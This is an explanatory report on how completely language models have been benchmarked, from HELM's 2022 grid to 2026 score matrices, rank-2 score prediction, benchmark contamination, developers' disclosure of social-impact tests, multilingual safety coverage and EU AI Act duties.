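Two scores in the same row might also not be comparable because some models had seen the test material, or material very much like it, during training. BigScience had trained T0++ on 55 datasets to make it better at new tasks, and six of those were HELM core scenarios: BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, IMDB and both summarization datasets. GPT-3 had seen a small fraction of the material from six scenarios, including BoolQ and HellaSwag. So some models had an advantage of unknown size in the two best-known rows of the grid, where comparison looked easiest. Liang and colleagues flag the cases they knew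 about, but they could not check the rest because they had no access to most models' training data.

Scores could also go out of date, because a company can update the model behind its interface. Liang and colleagues found that companies were inconsistent in numbering versions and announcing changes. The researchers recorded when they sent each query and assumed that the models did not change during testing.

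### Why developers picked different tests

Developers could choose their own tests, and other researchers had already objected to how the field chose benchmarks. Liang and colleagues open their paper by claiming that benchmarks encode values and priorities, citing Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020). They also cite *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, the critique of GLUE and SuperGLUE by Raji and colleagues.

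If these critics are right, a missing test often reflects what a developer cared about. Bommasani and colleagues accept a version of this for HELM. They write that benchmarks set a field's agenda, that the power to set it has tended to go with institutional privilege, and that they want others to help decide what HELM should include. Stanford still chose HELM's tests, though its list is better documented than a developer's.

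Some gaps exist because research traditions developed separately. Information retrieval has a long history, with its own datasets and specialized systems, and people who built general language models rarely tested on it. OpenAI's paper on Codex tested the model on a single dataset, which is unsurprising because Codex was built only to write code. T5 had many scores from fine-tuning that couldn't be compared with those of later models, which were tested by prompting. Google had no obvious reason to retest a 2019 model with prompting, which it wasn't built for.

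Developers also seem to have reported results on fewer datasets when they released a model without a research paper. In the sources that Liang and colleagues list, Cohere had only documentation (no datasets), Yandex had a page on a code-sharing site (one dataset), and EleutherAI's open model GPT-J had a blog post (five), all well below the median of 14. A company that releases a model without a paper can skip the tables of results that academic reviewers and readers expect. This is only three cases, though, and OpenAI's Codex had a paper with one dataset, while Google's LaMDA had a paper with none.

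### Whether cost and access explain the gaps

The cost of testing models through paid interfaces limited what outsiders did. Zhao and colleagues stopped at eight solved examples in most of their experiments because the fees for longer prompts were too high. The price of a test depends on the length of the text as well as the number of questions, so each example added to the prompt raises the cost of every question.

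HELM had better funding but ran into the same limit. Testing cost $10,926 for AI21's largest model, $8,440 for the full-size GPT-3 and $169 for the smallest GPT-3. AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI gave Stanford free credits to cover the fees. Liang and colleagues still left all the commercial models out of some prompt experiments and could not test all of OpenAI's models as fully as planned. They gave each test a priority from 1 to 4 and ran every model only on the top two levels.

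Cost is a poor explanation for gaps in the developers' own testing. Companies sometimes spend millions of dollars to build a single model, according to Bommasani and colleagues. At the prices Stanford faced, running HELM's tests on the most expensive model would have used about 1% of a $1 million budget. Labour was a larger obstacle. HELM took a team of 50 people one year, and a developer that wanted the same breadth before November 2022 would have had to collect and adapt the datasets itself. Adding a few more standard datasets, however, would have taken far less work.

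Outsiders could not fill some gaps because they had no access to the models. Stanford could not test Google's PaLM and LaMDA or three models from DeepMind (Gopher, Chinchilla and RETRO). It could include three closed models only because Anthropic and Microsoft let it use them. Google and DeepMind had published results for most of the five missing models, including results on 20 datasets for Gopher and 14 for Chinchilla. But no independent team could repeat those tests or run ones the developers had left out.

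Lack of access can't explain why three models had no public results, since none of them was closed. Anyone willing to pay could have tested J1-Grande or Cohere xlarge, and anyone could download YaLM, although running it took eight high-end graphics processors in Stanford's setup. One reason may be that some of these models were new. The version of Cohere xlarge that Stanford tested dates from June 2022, five months before HELM came out, which left other researchers little time to publish results for it. They may also have had little reason to test these models, since a paper that reports one more model's score on BoolQ is hard to publish, and a company that wanted the score on record could have run the test itself.

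## How complete is the record in 2026, and can missing scores be predicted?

Stanford kept adding models to HELM after November 2022. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 37 models from one version and checked their findings on seven models from the next. The tests changed too. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) describe HELM Lite, which has ten scenarios instead of 42 and costs less to run.

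Five of the ten come from the old core list: MMLU, OpenBookQA, NarrativeQA and both versions of NaturalQuestions. The others cover medicine (MedQA), law (LegalBench), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and translation (WMT 2014), which Stanford left out in 2022. Stanford dropped the popular BoolQ and HellaSwag. It was still updating the HELM Lite leaderboard when Hasan and colleagues copied its best scores in May 2025. Those scores use one measure per scenario, either a form of accuracy or overlap with a reference answer, whereas the core list had up to seven kinds of metric. Anyone who wanted to repeat the 2022 count on a current model would first have to choose which of Stanford's lists to use.

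### Counting public scores

Developers now report many more tests for each model. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found results for 40 language benchmarks in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 release and 43 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 release. The median in Stanford's wider 2022 count was 14.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who work at Microsoft Research, collected public scores into a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They began with a few well-known recent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and read each developer's announcement, technical report, page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks). These documents usually compare a model with its competitors, so the researchers read the competitors' documents too, and continued until they found no new models.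 They then searched a fixed set of public leaderboards for scores the developers had not reported.

In May 2026 the table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, for a total of 59,408 cells. Of these, 4,493 held scores, so the fill rate, the share of cells with a score, was 7.6%.

For their main analysis, they merged near-duplicates, such as the same model in two settings. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight models, repeating this until all the remaining models and benchmarks met the thresholds. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, a fill rate of 23.3%. They note that other thresholds would have been just as reasonable. With the same collection of scores, requiring only 10 scores per model gives a fill rate of 17.5%, while requiring 20 scores per model and 12 models per benchmark gives 47.8%.

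Comparing 7.6% or 23.3% with HELM's 17.9% doesn't show whether testing got worse or better, because the benchmark lists were made differently. Stanford wrote its list first and then looked for results, so some of its 16 benchmarks had none. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took their benchmarks from what people had reported, so each one has at least one score. Their list is also about 20 times longer. A model with scores on 7.6% of 316 benchmarks has about 24 scores, while a model with scores on 17.9% of Stanford's 16 has about three.

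Adding benchmarks to such a long list can also make the record look emptier. When one developer reports a score on a new benchmark for one model, the table gains a column with 187 empty cells. After Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated their collection in August 2026, it had 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The fill rate had fallen to 4.3%, although the average number of scores per model had risen from 24 to 31.

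Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, used only scores that developers reported themselves and found 10.3% of cells filled. For comparison, they found 64.2% filled in data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on a short list. Both counts treat one model in two settings as two entries.

The largest collection is Every Eval Ever, which volunteers fill with results from papers, leaderboards and test logs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks as of 4 May 2026. If each result had its own cell in a table of models against benchmarks, about 0.4% of the table would be filled. The share is so low mainly because the collection includes thousands of obscure models and benchmarks. Five companies built 23 of the 24 systems with the most results, so attention is also very uneven.

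| Collection | Models | Tests | Fill rate | Average scores per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's core list, before HELM | 28 | 16 | 17.9% | 3 |
| Public scores, May 2026, everything | 188 | 316 | 7.6% | 24 |
| Public scores, May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 23.3% | 31 |
| Public scores, August 2026, everything | 283 | 712 | 4.3% | 31 |
| Public scores, August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 15.0% | 38 |
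| Developers' own reports, 2026 | 354 | 148 | 10.3% | 15 |
| Artificial Analysis | 605 | 14 | 64.2% | 9 |
| HELM's public leaderboard, filtered | 83 | 207 | 56.9% | 118 |
| Every Eval Ever, May 2026 | 22,235 | 2,273 | about 0.4% | 9 |

The HELM row comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who applied the same filter to HELM's leaderboard scores as to their own. The filtered HELM table is more than twice as full as theirs. HELM and Artificial Analysis have the fullest tables here, and in each case one organisation ran one list of tests on many models.

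Comparing models requires tests they have in common, and these overlaps are still small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the largest groups of models that all had scores on the same benchmarks. Of their 84 well-documented models, 42 had scores on the same four benchmarks, 11 on the same seven, and only six on the same 13. This is an improvement on the T5 and Anthropic papers, which had no tests in common, but the table still doesn't allow a comparison of a dozen leading models on a dozen identical tests.

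### What "rank 2" means

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that many of the missing scores can be predicted from the known ones, because the table of scores is "approximately rank-2".

Suppose each model has two numbers, one for its overall strength and one for how far it leans towards coding and long documents and away from competition maths. Each benchmark has a starting score, which a model gets if both its numbers are 0, and two weights. The weights set how many points each unit of strength or lean adds.

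| Benchmark | Starting score | Points per unit of strength | Points per unit of lean | Model A (strength 2, lean 1) | Model B (strength 1, lean −1) | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Coding | 50 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 55 | 70 |
| Competition maths | 40 | 10 | −5 | 55 | 55 | ? |
| Long documents | 55 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 50 | ? |

Model C's developer has published only its science and coding scores, both 70. The lean has no effect on the science benchmark, so 60 + 10 × strength = 70, and model C's strength is 1. On coding, 50 + 10 × 1 + 5 × lean = 70, so its lean is 2. Its predicted scores are therefore 40 + 10 − 10 = 40 in maths and 55 + 5 + 20 = 80 on long documents. Models B and C have the same science score but differ by 30 points on long documents, so one number per model would not have been enough to predict their scores.

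A table has rank 2 if every cell is the sum of two products like these once the starting scores are subtracted. Adding a hundred more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't make model C harder to predict, because its two numbers would determine those scores too. Real scores only roughly follow this pattern. The weights are also unknown at the start, so an algorithm has to estimate them together with the models' numbers from the filled cells.

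### How close the real table comes

To test the idea, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, filled in the table using different numbers of factors, and measured the error on the hidden scores. Two factors gave the smallest error. With more, the algorithm presumably began to fit noise. To check that it wasn't just copying scores from close relatives of each model, they repeated the test with the 17 newest models removed as a block and predicted each one separately. Two factors were still best on the transformed scale they adopted, though on raw scores one, two or three factors did about equally well.

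They also examined the groups of models with no missing scores. Two factors explained 97.6% of the variation among the 42 models scored on the same four benchmarks, and 91.2% to 95.9% in the other groups.

"Over 90%" is less impressive than it sounds because these blocks are small. A block with four benchmarks has at most four factors, so the best two must explain at least half of the variation, whatever the scores are. A block with six models has at most five factors, so the best two must explain at least 40%. The real shares are well above these minimums, but even the largest block covers only 13 of the 133 benchmarks.

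The first factor is easy to interpret because all 133 benchmarks have a positive weight on it, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest while very small models score lowest. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents tending to be on one side and competition maths and web search on the other. It doesn't rank models by quality, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 scores above GPT-5.5 on it.

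Earlier researchers had found similar patterns, although with different numbers of factors. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, among 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 open models on 12 benchmarks. The number evidently depends on which models and tests are included, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe rank 2 as a property of their current data that may not last.

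### Predicting hidden scores

Their prediction tool is called BenchPress. It first stretches the percentage scale, because scores bunch up near 0 and 100. A score s becomes log(s / (100 − s)), which turns 50 into 0, 90 into 2.2 and 99 into 4.6, so going from 90 to 99 counts for about as much as going from 50 to 90. Next it puts all benchmarks on a common scale with the same average and spread. It then estimates each cell as

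prediction = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂)

Each offset is the difference between the overall average and the average of that model or benchmark. a₁ and a₂ belong to the model, and b₁ and b₂ to the benchmark. The algorithm fits them to the known scores, with a small penalty for large values. BenchPress then converts the result back into an ordinary score. It therefore uses three numbers for each model, which are its average, a₁ and a₂.

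To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gives a median error of about 10 points.

They also looked for a small set of benchmarks that best predicted scores on the rest. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), the Codeforces rating (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five.

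These figures somewhat overstate how accurate the predictions are, for reasons Zeng and Papailiopoulos give. They chose the five benchmarks on the same table they used to measure the error, and they counted the scores on those five as perfect predictions. The average model has 31 scores, so up to 16% of the errors were zero by construction. They warn against treating these five benchmarks as a permanent recommendation.

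A more realistic test used 27 models released between early and late 2025. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only older models and a few of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, about as bad as guessing the average. It fell to 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is again low partly because known scores are counted as having zero error. For example, xAI's Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten of them known, nearly half of its errors were zero.

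An error of 4.6 points is small when judging whether a model scores about 40 or about 80 on a test, but large when choosing between leading models, which often score within a few points of each other. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used predictions to decide which of two models was better on a benchmark, they were right for 92.1% of the pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points and 83.8% of all pairs.

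Some errors are much larger than the median. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated ranges that should contain the true score 90% of the time. A typical range was 27 points wide, so a prediction of 70 would have a range of about 56 to 84. They can identify the more reliable predictions in advance, mainly by checking whether several methods agree and whether the benchmark has plenty of scores. For the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

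### Whether an empty cell hides much

If hidden scores are this predictable, a missing score may leave little unknown. A developer who skips a twentieth maths benchmark probably knows roughly what the result would be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare 132 benchmarks in pairs, and 127 of them correlated with at least one other at 0.85 or more, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They concede that some of these correlations are accidental. A test of professional work and a test of web searching correlated at 0.99, but only five models, all leading ones, had scores on both.

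HELM's own results suggest that much of what it measured could also have been guessed. BenchPress predicted the scores in HELM's leaderboard table with a median error of 2.9 points. Guesses that ignored the model and used each benchmark's median score were off by only 4.1 points.

Nobody could have made those predictions in 2022, however. BenchPress needs a fairly full table, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos require at least 15 scores for each model and eight models for each benchmark. Stanford's grid had only 80 results before HELM, so at most five models could have had 15 scores. No benchmark could then have had eight models, and the filter would have left an empty table. A looser filter would have helped little, because a typical model had about three results, and a single known score was nearly useless in the test on new releases. Burnell and colleagues could find the redundancy in HELM's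 scores only because Stanford had filled the grid.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos could also check their predictions only against published scores. If developers tend to leave out tests on which their models do badly, the missing scores will often be lower than predicted, and no experiment with published scores would show it. They acknowledge that the gaps aren't random, since popular models and benchmarks have far more results than others.

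Some kinds of test are harder to predict than others. More than half of the 133 benchmarks measure coding, maths, or the use of tools to complete longer tasks, and scores on these help predict each other well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a suite of safety tests had the weakest link to the other benchmarks. Its closest match was HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, with a correlation of 0.62. The median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match.

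Perlitz and colleagues found that testers could cut the computing needed for HELM about 100-fold, with little change in the ranking of models, by asking fewer questions in each scenario while keeping all the scenarios. With a tenth of the questions the ranking was nearly the same, and with a four-hundredth the models still fell into the same small groups. This may be evidence for testing models on every scenario rather than skipping some.

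Changing the scenarios, by contrast, often changed the ranking and the winner. Perlitz and colleagues simulated other choices of scenarios by drawing 16 at random from HELM's 16, a thousand times, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They advise against saving money by leaving out whole datasets. For a fixed number of questions, asking a few on every scenario is therefore more informative than asking many on a few scenarios.

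This can be reconciled with the rank-2 result. One factor for overall strength can separate strong models from weak ones, and any reasonable selection of tests will reveal it. The order of models with similar strength depends on smaller differences, which vary with the tests. HELM's ranking also counts how often each model beats the others, so a one-point lead can matter as much as a twenty-point lead.

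Prediction also can't cover questions that aren't in any benchmark. A table of scores from before HELM would have had no column for the scenarios that HELM was the first to use. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many thousands of concepts. They ran ten widely used benchmarks through a small Llama model and recorded which concepts the questions activated.

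The ten benchmarks did not cover 314 concepts, about 1%. Many of these concerned law or the assistant's own instructions. One of the least covered concepts was that an assistant should keep professional boundaries when a user asks it to role-play, which a company with a chatbot might well want to test. The 1% figure doesn't measure how much is missing, because the method finds only gaps that the tool has a concept for, and many of its concepts are irrelevant to any sensible test.

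Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't argue for abolishing the predictable benchmarks. They write that running a test can still show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the questions before, and how it handles new kinds of data. Test results also influence what developers try to improve. A predicted score provides none of this, because it comes without any answers to read. It is also only a headline score, so it would miss weaknesses like the one Liang and colleagues found in a model whose accuracy on NarrativeQA fell sharply when the text contained small changes such as typos.

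### When a filled cell misleads

A published score can be more misleading than a missing one. Hasan and colleagues showed this by building models to cheat on HELM Lite. They fine-tuned small, old language models, none with more than 220 million parameters, on the test questions and answers, which Stanford publishes so that others can check its work.

In one experiment, researchers trained a version of BART on the test questions of nine scenarios and left out the tenth. The model had 69 million parameters, about 2,500 times fewer than GPT-3, but it beat the best score on the leaderboard in all nine. It got 88.5% on MMLU, where the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 80.9%, and 99.8% on NaturalQuestions without a supporting text, where the leader had 50.2%. On OpenBookQA, the omitted scenario, it scored 0%, compared with 97.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guessing among the four answers would get about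 25%, so BART had probably not even learned to answer in the right form.

Hasan and colleagues say this was a deliberate worst case, and a developer who did it openly would fool nobody. Accidental leaks are smaller and harder to notice. For example, T0++ and GPT-3 had both seen some of HELM's material in training. The experiment shows that a model can score excellently on nine tests and have almost no ability on the tenth. BenchPress relies on a new model behaving like the models already in the table, so it would presumably have predicted a high tenth score from nine like BART's.

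Ordinary mistakes and differences in method can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Batzner and colleagues mention two published MMLU scores for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because they were produced with different testing software. They also reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the answers with Stanford's records. On one reasoning test, Stanford's record for Pythia, a family of open models, contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. In the rerun, the models wrote answers and got low scores above zero, but any tally of coverage would count Stanford's zeros as results.

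Readers usually can't spot such cases from the published numbers. In Every Eval Ever, 98% of the results don't record which platform ran the model. Lin and Lin found conflicting test settings within 38 of their 148 benchmarks, although developers had documented every score in the study. It is also unclear how much of the public table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled is independent testing. They estimate in one place that about half of the scores came from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five came from the developer.

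Comparing predicted scores with actual test results could help find unreliable scores in the record. If a model scores 15 points above what its other results suggest, the developer may have made real progress on that kind of task, the test questions may have leaked into training, or someone may have used a different scoring method. Someone could examine the model's answers to find out which.

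## What do developers report about harms today, and why do they leave tests out?

Maths and coding scores seem to be a poor guide to a model's harms, so readers depend on someone testing for harms and publishing the results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) counted how often developers do this.

The study appeared online in November 2025 and at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. It covers the release reports for 186 models from 54 developers. A release report is everything the developer published with the model, such as a technical report, a blog post or a model card (a summary of what a model is for and how it performs). The study also covers 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards, and 211 of the 248 came entirely from outsiders. The search ended in October 2025, so no model from 2026 is included.

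They looked for seven subjects:

- bias, such as stereotyped associations
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some groups of people or some languages
- environmental costs
- privacy, for example whether a model reveals personal data from its training text
- financial costs
- data and moderation labour, meaning the conditions of the people who label training data and filter harmful material

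HELM measured versions of the first four but left out privacy. The last two are not tests of a model, and usually only the developer has the facts about labour.

Reuel and colleagues excluded tests that developers ran jointly with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because those tests concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. A developer could publish a lot about such dangers and still score zero in this study.

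### A scale for detail

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. The examples below are invented. CrowS-Pairs is the stereotype benchmark that Meta used for OPT.

| Score | What the report contains | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a general remark | "Bias is a challenge for the whole field." |
| 1 | A vague mention of testing or of the problem | "We check our model for bias." |
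| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "Our model scores 62 on CrowS-Pairs." |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same score, with the prompts, the scoring method, results for other models and the benchmark's known weaknesses |

The rules for environmental impact and financial cost are slightly different. A report scores 1 if it gives only technical details, such as chip type and running time, from which a reader could estimate the impact or cost. It scores 2 if it gives an actual figure, and 3 if it also explains how the developer calculated that figure.

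Sixteen volunteers with AI research backgrounds did the scoring. For a random sample of 20 releases, two people scored each subject independently. Their agreement was 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is decent for a scale that relies on subjective terms like "vague".

The scale measures how much developers disclose about their tests, and Reuel and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests themselves. A developer who fully describes a badly designed bias test gets 3, while one who tests carefully for months but writes only one sentence about it gets 1. Reuel and colleagues give the example of bias tests that recognise only two genders, which a report could still document perfectly. They argue that nobody can judge the quality of a test without knowing how it was done, so disclosure must come first. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind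 the study, estimates that only about 3% of the scores it has since collected come with complete documentation of the test setup.

### Two thirds of the cells are empty

| Subject | Release reports that mention it, out of 186 | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Disparate performance | 65 (35%) | 386 |
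| Bias | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 (8%) | 0 |

A third-party evaluation here is one outside source's assessment of one model. Pairing each of the 186 reports with each of the seven subjects gives 1,302 cells, and developers left 873 of them (67%) empty. This count is generous to developers, because a single vague sentence is enough to fill a cell.

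Developers averaged 0.77 on the scale and third parties 2.64. Reuel and colleagues conclude that third parties cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers do. This is probably right, but the two averages exaggerate the difference in level of detail.

Every release report has a score for all seven subjects, including zeros for those it leaves out, while third-party sources have scores only for the subjects they cover. A peer-reviewed paper about toxic output, for example, will describe its toxicity test and won't get a zero for leaving out energy use. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7, still almost a point below third-party sources, so developers also gave less detail on the subjects they did report.

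The 0.77 average also includes results that developers published after release. Release reports alone average about 0.56, and later results average about 2. OpenAI published nothing on these subjects when it released GPT-3.5, and published fairness results a year and a half later. Google published environmental information on Gemini 2.0 between six and eighteen months after release, as did Mistral for Mistral Large. Reuel and colleagues point out that by then many people may already have chosen a model.

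About half of third-party evaluations concern sensitive content, so the third-party average mostly reflects that subject. Third-party estimates of financial costs typically scored only 1. Third parties also focus on popular models, especially GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, so users of a less popular model may find no evaluations from either its developer or third parties.

Outsiders cannot fill some of these gaps. Anthropic did not mention environmental impact in any of its nine release reports, and Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluation of it either. Outsiders can measure the electricity that an open model uses on their own machines, but for a closed model they would need figures from the company. Labour is an even clearer case, since developers made 15 brief or partial disclosures and no one else reported anything.

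Average scores differed a lot between developers. Google averaged 1.30 over 15 releases, Meta 1.18 over eight, OpenAI 0.74 over 17 and Mistral 0.32 over 11. Eleven of the 54 developers scored zero on every subject, including xAI, which had three releases. Developers of open models gave more detail on environmental and financial costs, perhaps partly because naming the chips used in training is enough to score a 1 on both.

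### Reporting declined, though not everywhere

The average score for environmental costs fell from about 1.6 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023 and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The bias score fell less, from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025. Bias reporting increased again in the last quarter of the study, but that quarter had only 11 releases.

Part of this may come from changes in who was releasing models. The later years include many more releases, a lot of them from Chinese companies, which averaged 0.31 compared with 0.72 for American developers. Following a single developer avoids this problem. Meta's scores were:

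| Release | Bias | Sensitive content | Disparate performance | Environment | Privacy | Finance | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, May 2022 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 1, February 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
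| Llama 3.3, December 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Meta published detailed results on bias and sensitive content for OPT but mentioned both only vaguely for Llama 4. It had the people and methods to report these results in 2022, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the change. Reuel and colleagues found declines at Google and Anthropic similar to Meta's on bias. Meta's environmental reporting stayed at the top of the scale for every release except Llama 3, against the general trend.

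### What the interviewees said

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for about half an hour each. The study calls them developers, somewhat loosely. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. Seven were based in the United States and none outside North America and Europe. The researchers found them through their own contacts, so the interviews can suggest reasons but cannot show how common each is.

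Interviewees indicated that companies disclose information mainly when it helps customers adopt the product or a law requires it, and otherwise give low priority to publishing facts about data sources, labour and infrastructure.

Concern for reputation can encourage testing or discourage publication, depending on the subject. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because it can embarrass them, and their risk managers understand that kind of damage. Bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. This is consistent with developers reporting on sensitive content more often than on any other subject. An employee of one company called the environment a "touchy subject" and said that firms report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

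Another company employee said that bias gets reasonable consideration but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". This is the study's most direct statement that a developer might test for something and choose not to talk about it, but it comes from one anonymous person.

Several interviewees blamed a lack of good methods for the missing tests. Many stereotypes depend on context, and the university researcher said no tests exist for some of them. Another interviewee found sensitive content easier to define and measure than the other subjects, at least within one culture.

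A lack of agreed methods explains the missing bias tests fairly well, because researchers still disagree about what to measure. It is a weak explanation for the gaps on environmental costs and labour. Free tools such as CodeCarbon estimate emissions from the hardware and the running time, and developers reported more on environmental costs in 2022 than they did later. For labour, a company could at least report whether its contractors meet published standards for fair working conditions, such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Concern about reputation and low priority seem better explanations for both gaps.

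These reasons differ from most of those behind the gaps before 2022. A missing BoolQ score usually came from habit or from separate research traditions, and few companies would have been embarrassed by it. A company can expect bad publicity from a poor result on bias or emissions, so it has a reason not to publish one. Reuel and colleagues suggest standard reporting templates and legal protection for developers who report in good faith. They also warn that new requirements could burden small developers and those in poorer countries most, and that drawing attention to gaps could lead companies to fill them superficially.

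### Safety tests in other languages

The study of release reports includes unequal performance across languages as one of seven subjects. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) looks at languages more closely, examining 51 multilingual benchmarks that together contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages.

Of the languages covered, 48 appear in only one dataset (22%, although the survey's summary gives 36%). The ten languages with the most digital text and tools have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 task categories. The 160 languages with the least typically have tests in one to three categories, usually including translation or sentiment. The benchmarks include two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

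Safety is among the least covered categories. For the least-resourced group of languages, about 1% of the 178 pairings of a dataset with a language (which would be around two) concern safety or toxicity, compared with 7% for the ten best-resourced languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe safety coverage for low-resource languages as effectively nonexistent. But their 51 benchmarks are a selection, and they cite a 2025 paper that drew on more than 2,000, so there may be safety tests for these languages that they did not include.

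Translating English tests would fill cells quickly, and 56% of the pairings already rely on translated material. But translation works especially poorly for harms, because an insult or stereotype that matters in one country may have no English counterpart, so a test translated from English would not include it.

Developers rarely use even the tests that exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that developers reported no multilingual dataset for about a third of them. Developers reported safety tests in several languages for only four models: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the other 19, they tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

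HELM's core list in 2022 was also limited to English. Results for all 16 core scenarios, including every toxicity score, would not show how a model responds to abuse in Amharic or Khmer. This gap is still normal for new models in 2026, even though developers now sell their models around the world.

### What the law requires

If companies disclose mainly when a law requires it, what the law covers matters. The broadest rules are in the European Union's AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers of general-purpose models have had three main duties since August 2025: to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

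Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation that describes how they tested a model and what the results were, and an annex adds the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Regulators can ask to see this documentation, but developers do not have to publish it. A company could therefore comply fully and still score 0 on environmental costs in a study like that of Reuel and colleagues.

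Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document attempts to make them misbehave. The Act does not name the protocols. Regulators can also use benchmarks to decide which models belong in this group, as Reuel and colleagues note.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information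 on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A new EU rule gives AI providers a strong reason to test for a specific harm. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose image or video tool if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that providers will in practice have to show that their safeguards are adequate. They probably can't do this without testing, but they can choose which tests to run.

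The Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring are closer to the study's subjects, since they include checking training and test data for bias. The EU has postponed them until December 2027. They cover systems built for a particular use, so a general-purpose model with no such use falls outside them.

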